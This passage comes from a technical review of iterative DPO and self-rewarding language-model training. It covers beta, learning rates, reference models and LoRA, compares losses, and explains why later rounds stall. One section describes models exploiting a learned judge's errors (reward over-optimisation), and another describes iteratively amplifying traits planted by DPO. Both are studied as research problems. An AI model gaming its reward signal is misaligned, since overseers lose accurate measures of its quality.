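| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers; evaluator is the same model | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning; evaluator from the same series | 8.9 |
| Fine-tuning; evaluator from an older series of the same family | 2.8 |
| DPO on the teacher's preferences; evaluator is the same model | 5.2 |

The DPO result is the most relevant because the teacher only chose between two sampled answers, as a judge does in the loop. The effect was much smaller than when the student copied the teacher's answers. However, the experiment used a single round of training, and nobody has measured whether the effect grows over several. In a separate test on fine-tuned students, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting cut the GPT–Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to between 9 and 10%. A group that replaces a GPT-4 judge with an unrelated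 reward model could therefore lose a few points on a benchmark graded by GPT-4, even if its model's answers are just as good.

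## Training settings that change the result

Two teams can use the same prompts, pairs and judge and still end up with quite different models if their DPO settings differ. The main settings are β, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the choice of checkpoint, full or low-rank training, and the exact form of the loss. In an iterative pipeline, teams also choose which model each round starts from and which one serves as its reference.

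### Beta

A small β lets the model move further from the reference model. Both the self-rewarding pipeline and RLHF Workflow used 0.1, a common value. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) found that this value did serious damage on one task.

One group trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on maths problems that it had solved in all eight attempts. Since every answer was right, the model judged which solutions were better written. After one round of DPO, the group tested the model on 200 harder problems, with eight attempts at each. The learning rate and the number of passes over the training data were the same for every β.

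| Training | Accuracy per attempt (pass@1), % | Sums solved at least once in eight attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63 | 51.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.62 | 51.00 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06 | 26.00 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50 | 31.00 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75 | 38.00 |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81 | 52.00 |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56 | 53.00 |

DPO halved the model's accuracy at β = 0.1, the common value, but raised it by almost 3 points at β = 5. A team that tried only β = 0.1 would have concluded that DPO doesn't work here. Even the best DPO run scored 1.1 points below supervised fine-tuning, but that is a small gap on 200 questions, and accuracy was still rising at the largest β in the sweep.

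Hiss and colleagues suspect that noisy labels made the large β necessary. The model's rankings agreed only weakly with those of the much larger Qwen3-30B, with an average rank correlation of 0.15. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived a formula that helps to explain this. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, DPO pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards

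$$h(y_c) - h(y_r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

When labels are equally unreliable, a smaller β produces a much larger change in the model. With 40% of the labels wrong, the predicted gap at β = 0.1 is 4.1, which makes the chosen answer about 58 times as probable relative to the rejected one as it was before training. At β = 5, the same error rate gives a gap of 0.08 and a factor of only 1.08. The formula is reliable only for the direction of the effect, because it treats each pair in isolation, and in one of Xu and colleagues' tests the measured gaps were 25 to 35 times larger than predicted.

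A large β isn't generally safer. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned one-off DPO in four setups, and the best β was below 0.1 every time:

| Model and preference data | Best β | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries of Reddit posts | 0.05 | 7e-7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 1e-6 |
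| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 1e-6 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 3e-7 |

The best value in Hiss and colleagues' sweep was between 100 and almost 1,700 times higher than these. Teams cannot safely carry any default over to a new task.

β also means different things in different losses. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO, a popular variant without a reference model, averages them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 1.0 for SimPO. These sound like opposite choices, but for an answer of about 330 tokens they scale the log-probabilities by the same amount.

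### Learning rate, passes and checkpoints

The learning rate sets the size of each update. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, the best rate for DPO on Mistral 7B was less than a third of the best rate on Llama 3.1 8B with the same preference data. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, higher learning rates made planted traits grow more but also made the models quite incoherent. β and the learning rate both affect how far training moves a model, so the best value of one can depend on the other. Hiss and colleagues compared β values at only one learning rate, and a different β might have worked best at another rate.

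The number of passes matters because the DPO loss has no natural end point. For one correctly labelled pair, Xu and colleagues showed that the gap between the log-ratios eventually grows as

$$h(y_c) - h(y_r) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log(\beta^2 t)$$

where $t$ is the training time. The growth slows down but never stops. At β = 0.1, each doubling of the training time adds about 7. IPO, a variant with a squared loss, instead pulls the gap towards a fixed target. In tests on seven models, IPO's gap stayed below 8, against a target of 5, while DPO's ended between 204 and 1,540.

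Runs with the same number of updates can move a model by very different amounts. When Xu and colleagues repeated a DPO run with four random seeds, the gaps after 1,000 updates were 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. The gap's correlation with accuracy on AIME problems was only about 0.13, so a bigger gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the result of a comparison. In a separate experiment on hard sums, Hiss and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones, either at random or by the model's own judgements of quality. Accuracy stopped improving halfway through training with random pairs, but kept improving until three-quarters of the way through with judged pairs, which had a reported advantage of 5.4 points. A comparison at the halfway point would have understated that advantage. The training curves didn't show when to stop, because the gap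 between chosen and rejected answers kept growing in both runs.

Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.8 points, which is typical of Gorbatovski and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results for 8B models. The highest of the five scores will then be about 0.9 points too high on average. Hiss and colleagues avoided this by choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set.

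### Where each round starts and what serves as reference

Three schemes are in use. Here $\pi_0$ is the model before the first round and $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model from the previous round.

| Scheme | Round $t$ starts from | Reference in round $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, moving reference | $\pi_{t-1}$ | $\pi_{t-1}$ | Pang and colleagues' mathematics pipeline |
| Continue, fixed reference | $\pi_{t-1}$ | $\pi_0$ | RLHF Workflow |
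| Restart | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ | Xiong and colleagues' 2023 variant |

The reference determines how much change the loss permits in total. Suppose that each round trains to the best possible solution and that the judge's reward $r$ never changes. One round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $T$ rounds

$$\text{moving reference: } \pi_T \propto \pi_0\,\exp(T r/\beta), \qquad \text{fixed reference: } \pi_T \propto \pi_0\,\exp(r/\beta)$$

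Three rounds at β = 0.1 with a moving reference allow as much change as a single round at β = 0.033. With a fixed reference, extra rounds can bring the model closer to the solution without changing what that solution is. Real runs stop well before reaching it, so the result can also depend on the starting point.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* compares the first scheme with the third. The group first used DPO to plant a trait in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or cynicism about people. Each later cycle then had three steps:

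1. Sample the chosen answers from the previous cycle's model, $M_{t-1}$.
2. Sample the rejected answers to the same prompts from the initial model, $M_0$.
3. Run DPO on these pairs. In the continuing version, $M_{t-1}$ is both the starting point and the reference. In the restarting version, $M_0$ is both.

GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. When training continued from the previous cycle's model, optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, cynicism grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back. The answers mostly stayed coherent, except in three runs that combined a small β (0.025 or 0.05) with 120 or 160 pairs per cycle.

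When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stayed level. They grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, and that growth stopped after the second cycle. The group suggests restarting as a defence against unwanted traits.

That advice may not hold for longer rounds. By Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum, a fully trained restarting cycle would give

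$$M_t \propto M_0\left(\frac{M_{t-1}}{M_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, this multiplies every existing log-ratio by 10 in each cycle, compared with 11 in the continuing version, so full training should amplify a trait under either scheme. But each cycle in the main experiments used at most 160 pairs, which the model saw once in batches of two, so it made at most 80 updates. Restarting discarded those updates each time, while continuing let them accumulate. The benefit of restarting may therefore come largely from less training in total, which would also explain why the exception had a large dataset.

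The experiment changed the starting point and the reference together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Two other tests each changed only one of them. In RLHF Workflow, Dong and colleagues kept the reference fixed and saw no visible benefit from restarting each round. Xu and colleagues changed only the reference, training an 8B DeepSeek model on pairs of its own answers to mathematics problems and replacing the reference with the current model at regular intervals. The table shows how often the trained model gave the better answer a higher probability.

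| Reference model | Best accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 50 |
| Replaced every 2,000 updates | 68 |
| Replaced every 1,000 updates | 71 |
| Replaced every 500 updates | 71 |
| Replaced every 200 updates | 73 |
| None (SimPO) | 75 |

These results suggest that the reference model matters more than the starting point. The evidence is thin, though, because one group measured how well models recognise the better answer and the other measured how well they write one.

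Whether a result reproduces can also depend on which models the rerun reuses. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* includes 340 attempts to reproduce runs in which a trait had grown under repeated supervised fine-tuning. The trait grew again in 43 of the 170 attempts that reused the original first model and changed only the later random seeds, but in only 1 of the 170 that also retrained the first model. Growth under continuing DPO was much less fragile and appeared across a wide range of settings. Still, a rerun that starts from a released first-round model is an easier test than one that starts from scratch.

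### Full and low-rank training

Full training adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $a$ is a scaling constant. At the rank of 64 that Xu and colleagues used, LoRA trains about 3% as many parameters for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix as full training does.

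LoRA runs tend to use higher learning rates than runs without it. The rate was 5e-6 in Hiss and colleagues' β sweep, 1e-5 in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* and 2e-5 in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who don't mention LoRA, used between 3e-7 and 1e-6 for DPO. A team that switches to LoRA but keeps the original learning rate will probably undertrain the model. None of these groups ran the same pipeline with and without LoRA, so it is unclear how much using LoRA matters once each version has a suitable learning rate.

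LoRA can also change the reference model without anyone noticing. Xu and colleagues computed the reference model's probabilities by switching off the LoRA matrices, which avoids loading a second model. If round two keeps training the matrices from round one, switching them off restores the original model, which is the right reference only if the reference is meant to stay fixed across rounds. To use the round-one model as the reference, a team has to merge the matrices into the main weights before round two or keep a separate copy.

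### How much the choice of loss matters after tuning

Researchers who propose a new loss usually claim that it beats DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses, including DPO, with the same starting models and preference data. They tried at least six values of β for most of the losses, with three or four learning rates for each value, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning. The group added a β and a separate fine-tuning stage to both.

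Adding a separate fine-tuning stage and tuning β changed results enough to reverse comparisons between methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original form had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, below DPO's 23.4%, but it reached 24.1% after a separate fine-tuning stage. On the Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

After tuning, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% on the summaries. With 500 test posts, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The eighth, ASFT, had a win rate of 87.2%. The losses were also hard to separate on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback.

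On the larger models, one difference remained, between pairwise and pointwise losses. The pairwise losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The other four are pointwise and push the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference on every metric. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B. A lucky setting is unlikely to explain the split, because it remained on the 8B model when the researchers averaged the results of each loss's three best settings.

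These results all come from fixed preference data, and Gorbatovski and colleagues caution that the conclusions may not carry over to iterative training. In an iterative pipeline, the loss also affects the answers that the next round trains on, so a small difference between losses could grow or disappear.

Changing the task can also reverse the ranking of methods. Hiss and colleagues compared DPO with σ-RRHF, a loss that trains the model to imitate the best answer and to fit the ranking of the others. When the model judged its own answers, σ-RRHF scored 5.2 points higher than DPO on the sums but 13.9 points lower on GSM8K. The likelihood term that some mathematics pipelines add to DPO has also had mixed results.

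Xu and colleagues tested whether the ranking of losses changes with the pipeline. They first ran preference training directly on UltraFeedback. They then followed the SimPO paper's order, with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, before preference training. They used five seeds per loss in each version. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the trained model favoured the better answer. TPO-S and TPO-H are the group's own losses.

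| Loss | Ministral-3-8B, direct | Ministral-3-8B, fine-tuned first | DeepSeek 8B, direct | DeepSeek 8B, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 60.2 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 0.4 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 49.2 ± 0.4 |
| TPO-S | 58.2 ± 2.2 | 50.4 ± 0.5 | 55.2 ± 1.9 | 49.2 ± 0.4 |
| TPO-H | 51.2 ± 1.1 | 50.8 ± 0.4 | 47.8 ± 0.8 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| DPO | 55.2 ± 2.8 | 48.0 ± 0.0 | 45.4 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 0.0 |
| KTO | 52.8 ± 1.5 | 48.0 ± 0.0 | 46.8 ± 1.1 | 49.0 ± 0.0 |
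| IPO | 45.2 ± 0.8 | 47.0 ± 0.0 | 43.4 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 0.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the ranking held. It roughly held on Ministral, where SimPO stayed first and IPO last, although TPO-H moved from below DPO to above it. On the DeepSeek model, all the losses scored within 0.6 points of one another. The paper's table has no results for the third model, Qwen3.5-9B.

Even the Ministral ranking is weak evidence, because every score after fine-tuning is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The averages are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five seeds and 100 test pairs. If the test set was that small, SimPO's lead over DPO amounts to about three pairs. The small spread between seeds doesn't show that the lead would hold on other pairs, since every seed would have been tested on the same ones.

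The losses also ran with default settings. DPO's β was 0.1, which is 2 to 33 times the best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found, so some of DPO's deficit may come from its settings.

### Settings that papers leave out

Nobody seems to have counted which settings papers omit. Typical omissions are the reference model and the number of updates per round, which the self-rewarding paper does not report, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, which the Meta-Rewarding paper does not report. Even Hiss and colleagues, who publish their search ranges, leave the batch size out of the table for the β sweep.

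Papers also tend to list the final settings but not how many alternatives the researchers tried for each method. Gorbatovski and colleagues list both, so readers can see that their search wasn't perfectly even. On Mistral 7B, for example, they tried 11 values of β for ORPO and six for DPO.

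## Why later rounds gain less or make the model worse

Iterative DPO usually improves a model most in the first round or two. After that, the gains tend to shrink, and some runs make the model worse, as Chen and colleagues' did in round three. Researchers have proposed four explanations, each implying a different symptom and a different test.

| Explanation | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers grow longer | Raw win rate rises while the length-controlled rate stalls or falls | Penalise length and keep everything else the same |
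| Chosen and rejected answers become too similar | The score gap within pairs shrinks and progress slows | Take the rejected answers from the initial model |
| The model exploits the judge's errors | The judge's scores rise while an independent evaluator's fall | Retrain the judge on fresh labels, or use one with different errors |
| Damage carries over between rounds | The judge's scores and the evaluator's both fall | Train on the same pairs, with the initial model as starting point and reference |

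The explanations overlap. If a judge favours long answers, for example, a model that writes longer ones is also exploiting the judge.

### Longer answers

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds on OpenChat-3.5, a 7B model, with a 34B reward model as the judge. Under plain iterative DPO, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,376 to about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. In their results table, the raw win rate was by then 57.6% and the length-controlled win rate 45.5%. Their text gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, but 12 points is the gap between the two rates.

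Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss from round two onwards:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c)-h(y_r)] + \alpha\,(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round both log-ratios are zero, so plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the gradient. With the new term, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.88. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose chosen answer is the shorter one.

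| Training of OpenChat-3.5 | Length-controlled win rate, % | Raw win rate, % | Arena-Hard, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One-off DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty, three rounds | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The length penalty kept answers at about 2,000 characters and raised every score except the raw win rate. But plain iterative DPO had kept improving on AlpacaEval, even after adjustment for length. It did worse on Arena-Hard, where one-off DPO still scored higher than either three-round version. Length also can't explain the loss in arithmetic, because accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three even with the penalty.

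Snorkel AI blamed its model's long answers on a judge and an evaluator that both favoured length. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that the source of the training answers matters too. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for one round on pairs ranked by PairRM, using either UltraFeedback's existing answers or the model's own. The model trained on UltraFeedback's answers wrote 1,623 characters on average, and the one trained on its own answers wrote 2,198. PairRM ranked both sets, so its bias alone can't explain the difference.

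Chosen and rejected answers were much more alike when the model wrote both. They scored 0.86 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.64 in the existing data. Shen and colleagues suspect that the reward model has trouble ranking such similar answers, and that DPO then pushes too hard to separate them, which makes the model wordy. They did not test this by varying the similarity directly. The judge's bias could still contribute, because a slight preference for length is more likely to decide between two answers of nearly equal quality.

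Their loss takes into account whether the reference model already agrees with the judge:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c)-h(y_r)-\alpha\,s_{\text{ref}}]\big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}\Big], \qquad s_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

A pair gets more weight when the reference model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which makes $s_{\text{ref}}$ positive, and less weight when the model's ranking is the opposite of the judge's. The last term is the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used in mathematics.

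The loss partly acts as an implicit length penalty. Longer texts have lower total probability, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ tends to be positive when the chosen answer is the shorter one. The correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the difference in length was −0.47.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% with answers of 2,423 characters, compared with 26.4% and 2,736 characters for Snorkel's model. Shen and colleagues reported whichever round did best on Arena-Hard, one of their test benchmarks, so the results are slightly inflated. They also found that stronger base models had less trouble with answer length, and that SimPO produced the longest answers of the losses they compared, even though it averages over tokens to prevent this.

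### Pairs that become too similar

As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a self-rewarding run on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored both answers in each pair, and the average gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine over the run. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

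Wang and colleagues argue that training then collapses. The DPO gradient for a pair contains the difference between the gradients of its two answers, and they derive the bound

$$\big\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|z_c-z_r\|$$

where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the internal representations. If these converge and $C$ stays bounded, the gradient vanishes. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, which text isn't, so it is more of an intuition than a guarantee.

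Shen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation: that similar pairs make the gradient too large. Recording the size of the gradient in every round would be an easy way to check who is right. Even if the gradient does shrink, this may not slow training by much, because AdamW rescales its steps. A shrinking gap probably does more harm by making the judge err more often.

The length-controlled win rate of the self-rewarding baseline rose in all four rounds, from 8.7% at the start to 19.9%. Similar pairs may have slowed the model's improvement, but they did not make the model worse.

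The proposed fix draws on earlier and later versions of the model. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If its best one scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
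5. DPO on the upgraded pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method includes two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Their method reached 27.9%, and self-rewarding reached 19.9%. A version of their method without the future model reached 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from having the initial model's answers available as rejected ones. This comparison is close to the test in the table above, and its result supports the explanation. The result also fits Pan and colleagues' analysis, in which the choice of rejected answer matters only when that answer is hard to distinguish from the chosen one.

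Keeping the pairs apart did not remove the usual sign of length growth. With AutoJ-13B, an outside model, as the judge, the new method's raw win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% between its two rounds, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%.

### A judge with exploitable errors

A learned judge only approximates what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, while true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. This is usually called over-optimisation, and it becomes more likely as the trained model's answers become less like those the judge learned from.

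An obvious remedy is to retrain the judge as the model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human opinion, so they could measure true quality exactly. In each round, they used this large model to label pairs of fresh answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a small reward model on those labels, and then trained the language model against the small one with PPO.

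After one round, true quality collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality no longer collapsed at the same distance, and the small reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, while averaging several reward models helped little unless those models were larger.

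Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Runs that continued from the previous round's model over-optimised early and didn't recover, even though the judge kept improving. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.

Most iterative DPO pipelines are more vulnerable to over-optimisation because their judge is never trained on new outside labels. A self-rewarding model's judgements do change, but without such labels nothing corrects them if they drift from human opinion. However, Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very weak penalty on distance from the reference model, and a few short rounds of DPO may never move a model that far. Their results show how over-optimisation behaves, but not how often it causes the declines in DPO pipelines.

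In Liu and colleagues' run, the judge's average score for each round's training answers rose steadily, from −6.57 to −4.31, while accuracy in arithmetic fell. This could be over-optimisation, or the model may have lost arithmetic skills that its chat prompts rarely required. Running the same loop with a differently trained judge would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Damage that carries over

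In *TPMM-DPO*, the Llama-3.2-3B baseline fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. The paper attributes this to errors that build up because each round's model becomes the next round's reference. But the experimenters had deliberately swapped 10% of the preference labels. They also varied that share, and the table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model to the fine-tuned starting model.

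| Labels swapped, % | Round 1, % | Round 2, % | Round 3, % | Round 3 with merged reference, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With correct labels, plain iterative DPO was still improving in round three. In this setup, the common practice of replacing the reference model every round therefore led to a decline only when the labels were also noisy.

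Over-optimisation against the judge is an unlikely cause. The judge, UltraRM-13B, gave the model's answers a lower average score in round three of the run with 10% noise (0.589, down from 0.621). A model that was exploiting the judge should have scored higher. The drop in the table's second row is only 1.8 points on 1,000 test prompts and could be chance, but the win rate fell by 6.3 points on prompts from another dataset.

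The remedy in *TPMM-DPO* is to build each round's reference model from all the models so far. If $\theta^{(t)}$ are the weights after round $t$, the merged reference is

$$\theta^* = \sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

The shares $a_t$ are learned from preference data, and an extra term keeps them from concentrating on a single model. Without that term, the round-three win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%. With equal shares for all models, it was 63.7%.

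The merged reference also helped by 6.9 points when no labels were wrong, so it does more than reduce the effect of wrong labels. It can't make training work when half or more of the labels are wrong. No experiment used a fixed reference or restarted from the initial model, so simply staying closer to earlier models might have worked as well.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* shows that changes can build up without noisy labels or a judge. Besides the growth in planted traits, sentences in the most closely examined example were much shorter on average by the fourth cycle, and the style had become repetitive.

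That experiment is a reason for caution about the fix in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which also takes many rejected answers from the initial model. This keeps the training signal strong, but it may also keep pushing the model in the same direction, including in unintended ways. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* had a similar trade-off on a different task, where its descriptions of a model's internal activations became more accurate but also more repetitive with more rounds.

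### A theoretical case for more rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, argue that repeated rounds should make training more stable. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. The analysis assumes that:

- the best solution to each round's training problem is one that the model can represent;
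- the model gives its most likely answer, $y^*$, a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt and in every round;
- that answer is always ahead of the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma$;
- β is no larger than roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples per round.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that after $T$ rounds

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

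The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives low probability to its most likely answer. $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)$, so it is large when the initial model gives low probability to its most likely answers. The influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues say this is why self-rewarding can overcome a poor initial model.

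All the rounds after the first can together reduce the bound by at most half, because $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$ by the definition of $c$, so the term that shrinks, $B_T$, is never larger than the term that stays, $A$. The omitted constants could easily hide a factor of two.

The bound is also not useful for long answers, because it requires many more than $1/c$ examples. The self-generated answers that Shen and colleagues measured had a typical probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. The single most likely answer would be more probable than that, but the required number of examples would still be impractically large.

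A further problem is that confidence isn't quality. If training finds the exact solution, one round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. With β = 1, these become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5% after one round, and 86.6, 11.2 and 2.2% after two. The order of the answers never changes, so if the most likely answer is wrong at the start, each round makes the model more likely to give it.

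This reward doesn't match the judges in real pipelines either. Yuan and colleagues' model read each answer and scored it against written criteria, so it could give a high score to an answer it was unlikely to write. DICE and CREAM come closer, but their implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has *changed* relative to an earlier model. Log-probability also favours short answers, while chat pipelines tend to produce longer ones. The theory assumes that all answers have the same length, which removes this bias.

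*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewards based on a model's own confidence, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mainly on how often the initial model's confident answers were correct. Small training sets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise found that collapse became worse with more training problems, because what the model learned on one problem affected its answers to others. Under some conditions, however, extra data stopped doing harm. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' bound only improves with more data. Neither study covers self-rewarding with a scoring prompt, but both test rewards much closer to the one in the theory.

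### Is three rounds a limit or a habit?

Chen and colleagues call the drop in later rounds a known challenge and point out that self-rewarding and SPPO improved only up to the third round. But neither project ran a fourth. Snorkel's pipeline had three rounds because the team split its prompts into three parts, and the groups that rebuilt the pipeline copied the split.

Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding baselines are more informative because they ran for four rounds on five models. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent.

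| Base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 |

Three of the five models got worse in round three and recovered in round four, so anyone who had stopped at round three would have reported a decline. The gains got smaller on most models, and the 3B model hardly gained at all. The 70B result is the best evidence so far that self-judging works better at a larger scale, although these models had received no earlier preference training and had more room to improve than most models in earlier self-rewarding projects.

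Small dips are common even when researchers average several runs. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports averages over three runs for three related methods. One method's AlpacaEval 2 scores fell in round two and recovered in round three, and another's Arena-Hard score fell from 52.4% to 50.8% in round three. A drop of a point or two in the last round of a single run is therefore weak evidence that the method has reached its limit.

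Some declines are too large to dismiss. In *Timo* (2024), which trains models to reason about time, accuracy on problems that also involve mathematics fell from 63.9% after one round to 62.1% after two and 57.8% after three. By contrast, Rashidinejad and Tian's iterative DPO baseline still gained slightly in its third round, and Tu and colleagues' mathematics pipeline improved through six rounds once they raised the sampling temperature.

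Counting rounds is also misleading because a round has no standard size. *AIPO*, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *TPMM-DPO* all used a learning rate of 5e-7, but their batch sizes and datasets imply about 78, at most 156 and about 1,500 weight updates per DPO run, respectively. The *TPMM-DPO* baseline therefore made more updates in its first round than the Temporal Self-Rewarding baseline made in all four rounds. Shen and colleagues found that, for the same total amount of data, more, smaller rounds gave better peak results and more stable training.

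Running three rounds is therefore mostly a habit. Later rounds do gain less, but when a run starts to get worse depends on the judge, the noise in its labels and how far each round moves the model.

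## How gains are measured and what must be recorded to repeat them

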